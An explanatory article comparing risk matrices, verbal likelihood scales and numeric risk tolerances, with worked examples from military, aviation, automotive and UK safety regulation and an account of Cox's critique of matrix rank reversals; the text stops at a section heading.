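# Risk matrices and verbal likelihood scales as alternatives to numeric risk tolerances

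## What are risk matrices and verbal likelihood scales, and what is a numeric tolerance?

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk rating to each combination of a severity category and a likelihood category. A verbal likelihood scale is an ordered list of probability words, such as "remote", "unlikely" and "likely", with or without a numeric range for each word. Safety engineers mostly use risk matrices, while intelligence analysts use verbal scales, whose entries they call words of estimative probability. AI developers and regulators have recently started using both.

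A risk matrix or a verbal likelihood scale can take the place of a numeric tolerance, which is a maximum probability or frequency set for a specified harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Without a unit of time or exposure, such as the flight-hour, nobody could check whether an aircraft met the limit.

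### Hazard, likelihood and risk

The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS, 2021) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it has never hurt anyone. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deliberately defines "likelihood" broadly in its vocabulary *Risk management* (2021), so that people may judge or measure it and state it in general terms or as a probability or frequency. (Statisticians give the word a narrower technical meaning, which safety work ignores.) A likelihood also needs a time period, because an event that is unlikely this week may be close to certain over thirty years. In its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), NIST, the US standards agency, asks assessors to name one, such as the next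 six months or the next year.

Risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm, by the definition in Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013), part of an online dictionary of electrotechnical terms. "Combines" leaves the method open. The usual method is multiplication, which gives the expected loss. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, write it this way, where B is the harmful event:

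Risk = probability of B × loss if B occurs

A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths both have an expected loss of 0.001 deaths. Many people would still treat them differently, so expected loss is a convenient summary of a risk but may leave out things a decision maker cares about.

The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's glossary entry *risk acceptance* defines the term as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". This decision is separate from assessing the risk. The people who assess a hazard may know nothing about what it would cost to remove or what the activity is worth. Jensen and colleagues report that several writers therefore advise against letting a risk's position on a matrix determine whether it is accepted. Deciding whether to accept a risk requires a standard to compare it with. ISO calls such standards risk criteria,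 and a numeric tolerance is one kind.

### One hazard in three forms

Suppose a town swimming pool stores chlorine gas in cylinders. A valve could fail while a worker changes a cylinder, and the gas could kill the worker. An engineer estimates from failure records for this type of valve that the probability of such a death is 1 in 20,000 per year. The town council has to decide whether to keep the equipment.

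The engineer could report the hazard as a cell in a matrix. New Zealand's transport agency offers businesses an example in NZTA's *Risk matrix*, which multiplies a likelihood rank (across the top here) by a severity rank (down the side):

| Severity | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
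| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Scores from 20 to 25 count as extreme, and an activity with such a score must not go ahead. The safety team would probably rate the chlorine death "rare" and "catastrophic", for a score of 5. The council learns from this that the leak is far from the extreme band, and it can list the leak with every other hazard at the pool on a single page. But an almost certain nuisance with negligible consequences also scores 5, so a councillor who sees only the score can't tell it from a possible death. The score would also have doubled if one member of the safety team had argued for "unlikely" instead of "rare".

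A risk matrix takes estimates of likelihood and severity as inputs. Under the guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a team first estimates how likely and how severe each accident is, using expert judgement, past records or detailed modelling, and only then looks up the matching cell.

A verbal scale would instead give the council a sentence such as "A fatal chlorine leak is very unlikely in the next year." Unlike the bare score, this states the harm and the period. But "very unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities, even if the scale has a key. If the key defines it as anything below 5 per cent, the phrase fits both 1 in 25 and 1 in 20 million. The sentence also sets no limit on how likely a leak may be, so the council can't tell from it whether the risk is acceptable.

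In the numeric version, the engineer reports a probability of 1 in 20,000 per year and compares it with the council's limit of 1 in 10,000. The leak passes because its risk is half the limit. The engineer can also add such probabilities together. If the pool had ten separate hazards of the same size, the yearly probability of a death would be about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit if the limit covers the whole site. A matrix doesn't allow this calculation because, as the Ministry of Defence warns, it assesses safety issues one at a time.

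Comparing the estimate of 1 in 20,000 with the limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't show how far to trust the estimate. If the engineer would privately give a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000, the limit lies inside that range and the pass is partly luck. The comparison also doesn't explain why the council's limit isn't ten times stricter. An engineer can report the range along with the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence similarly recommends plotting a risk on a matrix with error bars instead of as a single point.

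### Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures

NIST sorts risk assessments by what their values mean outside the assessment. A qualitative assessment uses non-numerical categories, such as "low", "moderate" and "high". NIST considers these good for communicating with decision makers, but warns that experts drawing on their own experience could reach very different results unless each category has a clear definition or examples. It suggests that assessors record their reasons next to each rating.

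A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions are the same in every setting. A risk of 1 in 20,000 per year is half a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, whether at a swimming pool or a power station. This makes quantitative assessment the best basis for comparing costs and benefits. However, it takes expert time and sometimes special tools, and its rigour drops sharply when the figures include unnoticed subjective judgements.

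A semi-quantitative assessment falls between the two. It uses bins, scores or representative numbers that hold only within one scheme, so a 12 on the New Zealand matrix has no fixed relation to a 12 on another matrix. NIST gives the example of a 0–100 scale with bins at 0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100. NIST calls the difference between scores of 70 and 71 insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 significant. A reader who sees only the bins gets the reverse impression, since 70 and 71 fall into different bins while 36 and 70 share one.

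A matrix can be any of the three, depending on its axes. The Ministry of Defence gives an example of each: a likelihood axis that runs from "frequent" to "extremely remote", one with entries like "likely to occur once per year on one site", and one with bands such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year.

### Why arithmetic on ranks has no defined meaning

The New Zealand matrix, like many others, multiplies ranks. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey of English hospitals in which 99 of the 100 that replied used a five-by-five matrix filled in by multiplication. The hospitals sorted the products into coloured bands differently, which resulted in 28 distinct matrices. Multiplying ranks is a problem because they are numbers on an ordinal scale, which gives order but not distance.

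The standard account of measurement scales is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Lengths form a ratio scale. They can all be multiplied by a constant, as in converting feet to inches, and a plank twice as long as another will still be twice as long. Temperatures in Celsius form an interval scale. Converting them to Fahrenheit preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not ratios, such as 20 degrees being "twice" 10. Mineral hardness forms an ordinal scale, which allows any change that keeps the order. A calculation is appropriate to a scale only if its result still holds after any change the scale allows.

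Products of ranks fail this test. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several sets of numbers for the same five ranks, among them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both sets keep the order, so for an ordinal scale they are equally good. Now compare the chlorine leak (rare, catastrophic) with a loose ceiling panel at the same pool (unlikely, moderate):

| Numbers for the five ranks | Chlorine leak | Ceiling panel | Higher score |
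|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Ceiling panel |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Chlorine leak |

The council's priority has changed even though nothing at the pool has. Krisper remarks that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but readily do so once the words have numbers attached.

Adding ranks is valid, however, if each category is about ten times as large as the one below it. The ranks then behave like logarithms, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding a likelihood rank to a severity rank multiplies the quantities behind them. The International Maritime Organization's matrix, which the Ministry of Defence reproduces, adds a frequency index to a severity index to get a risk index. Such ranks are more than ordinal, since equal steps stand for equal ratios. With tenfold categories,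 the chlorine leak would score 1 + 5 = 6 and the panel 2 + 3 = 5, so the leak would come first. Multiplying the same ranks gives 5 and 6, which puts the panel first. Someone therefore has to define the categories before choosing the arithmetic.

Even a matrix with well-defined tenfold bands is coarse. One cell might cover probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year and harms between 1 and 10 deaths. The expected loss within that cell ranges from 0.00001 to 0.001 deaths per year, a hundredfold difference, but every risk in it gets the same rating.

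Stevens noted that psychologists often broke his rule by averaging ordinal data and got fruitful results, and he saw little purpose in outlawing the practice. The size of the error depends on how unequal the real steps between the ranks are. Multiplying ranks may well put hazards in a sensible order, but the ranks alone do not guarantee it.

### Expressing an estimate and expressing a limit

Arguments about words and numbers often run two choices together. One is how to express the estimate of a risk. The other is how to express the limit that the estimate has to meet. The pool could combine them in four ways:

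| | Limit in words | Limit in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in words | "Very unlikely", against "as low as reasonably practicable" | "Very unlikely", against 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Estimate in numbers | 1 in 20,000 per year, against "as low as reasonably practicable" | 1 in 20,000 per year, against 1 in 10,000 per year |

A likelihood word may be defined by a number. OPSS allows assessors to state a probability of harm as a figure, a description or both, and gives the example of calling anything above 50 per cent "very high". Whether assessors can test such a word against a numeric limit depends on its range. If "very unlikely" means below 5 per cent, they cannot use it to tell whether a risk is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, because most of the range lies above the limit and some of it below. The Ministry of Defence therefore advises against using a matrix to decide whether a system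 has met a quantitative target.

The opposite mixture, a numeric estimate with a verbal limit, is common in safety law and standards. "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be unreasonable. It can require reductions beyond a numeric tolerance. If a £200 valve would cut the probability of a chlorine death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, a council bound by ALARP should probably buy it, even if the old valve already meets the numeric tolerance.

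Numbers can also define the verbal labels in a limit. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Neither label covers the hundredfold range in between, so risks in that range need further judgement. Some limits don't include a probability. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger safeguards whether or not anyone has estimated the probability of harm.

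A person can want numeric estimates and still oppose a numeric tolerance, perhaps because developers might stop improving once they met it. Someone else might want the regulator to set a numeric tolerance while accepting that the evidence currently supports only rough categories.

### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of words and categories argue first that the evidence may be too sparse to support a number. NIST notes that information about threats may be vague and highly uncertain early in a project, and that an assessment should not be more detailed than the information can justify. A figure like 1 in 20,000 can look like a measurement when it is a guess. Jensen and colleagues add that categories spare a team from spending countless hours on the exact number for each row and column.

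Critics answer that a vague word makes uncertainty harder to see without removing it. Two experts can agree on "unlikely" without realising that one means 1 in 5 and the other 1 in 500. Krisper would drop matrices altogether and prefers simulation. An assessor gives a plausible range for each input, runs a simulation that draws from those ranges many times, and compares the resulting spread of losses with the losses the organisation is willing to bear. This addresses false precision because the ranges stay visible to the end, but someone still has to be able to defend them.

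## How do safety engineers use a matrix to accept or reject a risk?

MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, contains one of the best-known risk matrices. The rating in each cell determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, and no rating requires an engineer to reject it. Civil aviation, car makers and British safety law connect ratings to decisions in other ways, and only some of them attach numbers to their verbal categories.

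### How the matrix entered safety standards

The US Department of Defense first issued MIL-STD-882 in July 1969, according to Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*. That edition graded hazards but had no matrix. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace how later editions added one:

| Edition | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 882A | 28 June 1977 | Probability levels in words, still no matrix |
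| 882B | 30 March 1984 | A matrix in words, in an appendix |
| 882C | 19 January 1993 | A second matrix with numeric probabilities, and levels of risk acceptance |
| 882D | 10 February 2000 | A matrix in words, with numeric probability levels |
| 882E | 11 May 2012 | A matrix in the mandatory text |

The dates come from the covers of the standards *System Safety Program Requirements* (1984), the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) and its successors.

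McAllister, who worked for the US Air Force, and Turner, who worked for the defence company Raytheon, admit that the numbers were set "by committee (like a camel)". The committee had too few probability levels to make each one ten times smaller than the last, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. One in a million came from munitions work, where it "seemed unapproachable". In their account, nobody worked it out from a level of risk they judged acceptable.

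Matrices also spread into general risk management. The Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360 included a sample matrix in its 1999 edition. ISO 31000 replaced that standard in 2009 and contains no matrix, but its companion IEC 31010 lists the matrix among many assessment techniques. Governments also use matrices, for example in the UK's National Risk Register.

The US military still uses 882E. In June 2026, a standards catalogue listed the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an amended 882E, as the latest version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The department's options included revising it, cancelling it or adopting a non-government standard.

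### The categories and ratings in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of 882E, has four severity categories. A possible accident belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the results in that row:

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
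| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist:

| Probability | Description for a single item | Example numeric range |
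|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times in its life | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that it may be assumed not to occur | Under 1 in a million |
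| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | None |

The numeric ranges are in an appendix that offers guidance only. The mandatory text includes just one of them, defining "improbable" as generally less than one in a million. The Department of Defense generally prefers failure data to verbal descriptions, but it calls reliance on the descriptions "necessary and appropriate" when suitable data don't exist.

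A programme also has to choose the unit over which it measures probability. The appendix suggests several, including the life of one item, flight hours, miles driven and missile firings, and the choice can change the rating. Suppose a fatal fault has a probability of 1 in 2 million per flight hour, in an aircraft that flies for 10,000 hours. The fault is improbable when rated per flight hour, but its probability over the aircraft's life is about 1 in 200, which makes it occasional. The standard requires programmes to document the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least see which unit an engineer chose.

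The verbal and numeric definitions of likelihood are also sometimes inconsistent. An accident that "will occur several times" in an item's life can't also have a probability of 1 to 10 per cent over that life. The two definitions are consistent only if the probability refers to a much shorter exposure, perhaps a hundredth of the item's life.

Engineers then look up the rating:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
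|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A committee assigned each rating in this matrix directly, rather than by multiplication as in the New Zealand matrix. That doesn't by itself guarantee that the ratings put risks in the right order. A possible death always rates at least medium unless engineers eliminate the hazard. With formal approval, programmes may use different definitions or a different matrix.

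### Who accepts the risk

882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The Department of Defense (2020) names those authorities in its instruction on engineering defence systems:

| Rating | Who must accept the risk |
|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive of the military service or other component, or of the whole department |
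| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer |
| Medium or low | The program manager |

These officials must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must formally agree first. When a system enters service, this person speaks for the units that will operate it. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk. A September 2026 list from the Department of War, as the department now calls itself, shows the instruction still in force with no changes.

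Under the American system, a high risk can go ahead if a sufficiently senior official signs for it. This makes a named person answerable and leaves room for military need, which may justify a risk that would be unacceptable in peacetime. But the system sets no upper limit on risk, whereas an activity rated extreme on the New Zealand matrix must not go ahead.

It also makes the line between medium and serious risks important. A program manager answers for a program's cost and schedule, and can accept a medium risk without the users' agreement. A manager short of money therefore has a reason to hope the safety team rates a hazard "improbable" rather than "remote".

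### One hazard from assessment to acceptance

Suppose the army is buying a transport vehicle with a heavy hydraulic loading ramp. If a hose bursts while the ramp is up, the ramp could fall and kill a soldier underneath. Records from an older vehicle suggest that a hose bursts with the ramp raised in one vehicle out of 50 over its life, and that someone is under the ramp in one burst out of ten. So the probability of a death is 1 in 500 over a vehicle's life.

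The safety team rates the hazard catastrophic and occasional (1C in the standard's code), which makes it a high risk. The team records this initial risk as a fixed baseline in the programme's hazard tracking system and later adds a target risk, the level that the manager plans to reach.

The team has to consider mitigations in a set order. It first looks for a design that removes the hazard, such as a vehicle without a ramp, and then for design changes that make an accident rarer or less severe. It next considers engineered devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the team should avoid relying only on this final group, for example on a sign that reads "Do not stand under the ramp."

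The army needs the ramp, so the team adds a valve that locks it when the hydraulic pressure drops. If the valve fails one time in 100, the probability of a death falls to 1 in 50,000. The severity stays the same, because a falling ramp would still kill. The hazard is now catastrophic and remote, which is a serious risk. Adding a mechanical latch that also fails one time in 100 would lower the probability to 1 in 5 million, if the valve and the latch fail independently. The hazard would then be improbable and the risk medium, so the program manager could accept it.

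The team must also verify that the devices work. To be 95 per cent confident that a valve fails less than once in 100 uses, the team would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. A team could move the hazard just as far down the matrix by assuming that failure rate without testing the valve.

A risk may need to be accepted again if its probability changes. If mud jams the latches in service and they fail one time in ten, the probability of a death rises to 1 in 500,000. The hazard returns to the remote level, so a more senior official must accept the risk, with the users' agreement. If the latches had failed this often from the start, adding them to the valve would have cut the risk tenfold without changing its rating, because "remote" covers a thousandfold range.

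### Aviation's numeric limits

Civil aviation uses similar words as limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets how probable a failure may be according to its effect on the aircraft:

| Effect of the failure | How probable it may be | Approximate maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
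| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

"Remote" has a different meaning in aviation than in MIL-STD-882E, where it can describe a probability just under 1 in 1,000. Aviation also uses the flight hour as its fixed unit of exposure, while each programme under the military standard chooses its own.

European guidance also explains how the limit of one in a billion was derived. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. The figure of 100 is a round guess, but anyone who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate the limit.

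Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the limit. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the aircraft will lose both channels a thousand times as often. Because the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

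### Car safety without a failure probability

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, takes a different approach. Engineers classify each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is whether drivers and others could still avoid the harm. The main classes are roughly these:

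| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1–10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

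The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault could make a car brake at full force on a motorway. People could die (S3), the car spends much of its time on motorways (E4), and the driver behind may be unable to stop (C3). The total is 10, so the braking system needs ASIL D. If the fault could occur only while the car was towing a trailer, which it does less than 1 per cent of the time, exposure would drop to E2 and the required level to ASIL B.

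The integrity level determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the system to prevent the fault, but none of the classes used to set it measures how likely the fault is. For random hardware failures, ASIL D sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Software has no such target, because its faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, and engineers usually have no failure rate to look up.

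The Department of Defense made a similar choice for software in 882E. Engineers combine the severity of an accident with how much control the software has over the system, and the result determines how much analysis and testing they must do. A top score means that the design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable. For other hazards, the military standard gives less direction. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises it for doing little to define which mitigations each level of risk requires, and proposes using the car standard to help.

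### Green, amber and red

Many organisations colour their matrices. Red usually means that the activity must stop or change, amber that it may continue if the organisation has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable, and green that routine management is enough. In Britain, these colours often correspond to three regions of risk that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, describes in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001): unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

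HSE suggests an upper limit for the tolerable region of about a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It suggests treating risks below about one in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both groups. These figures apply to a person's total risk from an activity, so hazards that each meet the limit could together exceed it, as at the swimming pool.

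In the amber region, the organisation must meet its ALARP duty. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have interpreted this duty to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty also applies in the green region, although there is usually less left to do.

The loading ramp shows how this test differs from a rating. Suppose a British buyer orders 4,000 of the vehicles and values preventing a death at £2 million. Without the valve, the buyer should expect eight deaths over the life of the fleet. The valve would prevent nearly all of them, which makes it worth about £4,000 per vehicle, so a £300 valve is clearly required. The latch would then prevent only 0.08 further deaths, which makes it worth about £40 per vehicle. If it costs £150, the buyer has to decide whether a cost nearly four times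 the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and the law sets no fixed ratio. On the American matrix, the latch is attractive because it moves the risk from serious to medium.

A number attached to a word may therefore set a limit or only describe a hazard. "Extremely improbable" is a numeric tolerance expressed in words, because a manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. "Improbable" in 882E also has a number, but it only describes how likely the hazard is, and a more probable hazard may still be accepted. "High" has no number of its own and determines who signs for the risk. ALARP has no number either, although engineers often use numbers to apply it.

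### Why engineers use matrices

A team can use a matrix to rate dozens of hazards in an afternoon and save detailed modelling for the few that seem to need it. The Department of Defense also uses the ratings to decide which risks senior officials should look at. Its programme reviews, and its decisions to put systems into service, must address every serious and high risk. If a vehicle has 400 recorded hazards and 30 rate serious or high, the reviewers can concentrate on those 30. This screening works only if the initial ratings are roughly right, since a dangerous hazard rated medium may never reach a senior official.

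A matrix also gives people from different professions a common vocabulary. The Department of Defense intends its method for fire protection, occupational health and environmental engineers as well as safety specialists. The severity categories let them compare an injury, a fuel spill and a wrecked engine on the same scale. These comparisons depend on a value judgement, since the table puts a single death in the same category as a $10 million loss without explaining why.

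Finally, a team can use a matrix when it has no failure data. A new weapon has no accident record, but its designers still need to decide which hazards to fix first. Calling an accident "remote" lets them start work while changes to the design are cheap. The word also makes their judgement hard to check, because without a number, even a few accidents may not show that "remote" was wrong. The Department of Defense requires officials to accept a revised risk when accident reports or experience with similar systems show that the original rating was too low, but for a rare and fatal hazard, that evidence may come only after someone has died.

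## When does a matrix put risks in the wrong order?

A matrix can mislead even when every estimate used in it is right. It may give the same rating to risks of very different size, which critics call range compression. It may also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, which is a rank reversal. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when these errors occur, using the order of expected loss as the correct order. Many later criticisms, including Krisper's, build on his results.

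### What a two-by-two matrix can rank with certainty

Cox's simplest example has two likelihood categories and two severity categories. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and each axis divides at 0.5:

| Probability | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

Suppose hazards are equally likely to fall anywhere in this square, so that a hazard's probability doesn't depend on its severity. A quarter of them then rate high, a quarter low and half medium.

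A high risk is always larger than a low one, because its expected loss is above 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a low risk's is below 0.25. But a medium risk could have an expected loss close to 0.5 (a probability near 1 and a severity just under 0.5) or close to 0 (a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.01), so it may be smaller than a low risk or larger than a high one. Either of two hazards with the same rating could be the larger risk.

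If someone picks two hazards at random, the chance that one is high and the other low is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 12.5 per cent. Cox says typical matrices may be able to compare less than 10 per cent of pairs correctly and unambiguously.

These figures are easy to mistake for success rates. They count only the pairs whose order is certain, and the matrix often gets the other pairs right too:

| Ratings of the two hazards | Share of all pairs | How often the matrix reverses them |
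|---|---|---|
| High and low | 12.5% | Never |
| High and medium | 25% | About 2% of the time |
| Medium and low | 25% | About 17% of the time |
| The same | 37.5% | The matrix gives no order |

The 17 per cent is the probability that a low risk has a larger expected loss than a medium risk. The medium risk's expected loss is (1 + u) × v / 4 and the low risk's is a × b / 4, where u, v, a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The low risk's expected loss is larger when v is less than ab / (1 + u). The probability of this is the average of ab, which is 1/4, times the average of 1 / (1 + u), which is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. The product is about 0.17.

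The matrix orders five pairs out of eight and gets about one in 13 of those wrong. Tossing a coin to settle the ties would give the right order about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin every time. Even a two-by-two matrix would be crude but useful if hazards were spread this evenly.

### When every medium risk is smaller than every low one

Cox's most damaging result drops the assumption that probability and severity are independent. Suppose instead that worse accidents are always rarer, and that probability equals 0.75 minus severity. Some hazards on this line are:

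| Severity | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard on the line that rates low has a higher expected loss than any that rates medium. A hazard with severity c has probability 0.75 − c, so its expected loss is c × (0.75 − c), which equals 0.140625 − (c − 0.375)². The loss therefore falls as c moves away from 0.375. A hazard rates low when its severity and probability are both below 0.5, which means that c is within 0.125 of 0.375 and the expected loss is more than 0.125. Every other hazard on the line rates medium and has an expected loss of at most 0.125.

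If severities are spread evenly along the line, a third of the hazards rate low and two-thirds medium. The matrix gives different ratings to four pairs in nine, and all of them are in the wrong order. If ties are broken by coin toss, the matrix orders only 28 per cent of pairs correctly. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in this sense, because random ordering would get 50 per cent right.

Negative correlation between probability and severity is probably common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management tends to produce it, because organisations work hardest to make the worst accidents rare. A list of hazards may also leave out those that are both rare and trivial, because nobody records them.

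Negative correlation does not by itself reverse the order. If probability equals 1.25 minus severity, the two are perfectly negatively correlated, yet the matrix correctly orders every pair of hazards that it rates differently. Hazards near the middle of this line have a probability and a severity above 0.5, so they rate high, and they also have the largest expected losses. The order reverses when probability and severity add up to a constant between 0.5 and 1, because the largest risks then fall in the low cell. Whether a matrix is worse than random therefore depends on where the hazards lie relative to its cell boundaries.

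### Why red cannot touch green

Cox also asked what a matrix would have to look like to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, sets out his argument, which rests on three axioms about a matrix with red for its top rating and green for its bottom one:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
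- **Betweenness.** A line that rises in both probability and severity cannot go from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour. A small change in the inputs should not move a hazard from the bottom rating straight to the top.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image, and only cells that fit neither rule, or that lie between red and green, get an intermediate colour.

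The proofs use equal-risk curves. On a graph with severity along the bottom and probability up the side, all hazards with an expected loss of 0.3 lie on a curve where probability equals 0.3 divided by severity. The curve slopes downwards because a more severe hazard has the same expected loss only if it is less likely. The cell borders are vertical and horizontal, so a curve that meets a border must cross it.

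Suppose a green cell lies directly to the left of a red one, with the border at a severity of 0.6. The curve for an expected loss of 0.3 crosses this border at a probability of 0.5. A hazard in the green cell with a severity of 0.59 and a probability of 0.55 lies just above the curve, with an expected loss of 0.32. A hazard in the red cell with a severity of 0.61 and a probability of 0.45 lies just below it, at 0.27. The green risk is larger, which breaks weak consistency. The same happens when the red cell is directly above the green one, so red and green cells can never share an edge in a weakly consistent matrix.

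Nor can there be a red cell in the leftmost column or the bottom row. Each cell there reaches down to a severity or a probability of zero, so it contains risks smaller than some of those in the green corner cell. From these results and the other two axioms, Cox proves that the whole of the left column and bottom row must be green, and that the next column and row cannot contain red. With three colours, this leaves a single pattern for a three-by-three matrix:

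| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green |

It also leaves only one for a four-by-four matrix:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
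| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

These patterns guarantee only that every red risk is greater than every green one. If a three-by-three matrix divides its axes evenly, a hazard with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 is green, with an expected loss of 0.29. A hazard with 0.35 for both is yellow, though its expected loss is only 0.12. Cox treats yellow as a buffer between the other two colours, but most organisations read it as "medium".

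The patterns are also a poor fit for safety work. On the evenly divided three-by-three matrix, the bottom row includes every probability up to one in three, so a 30 per cent chance of the worst possible accident would be green. Nearly all the probabilities safety engineers deal with would fall in that row.

### Reversals under the military standard

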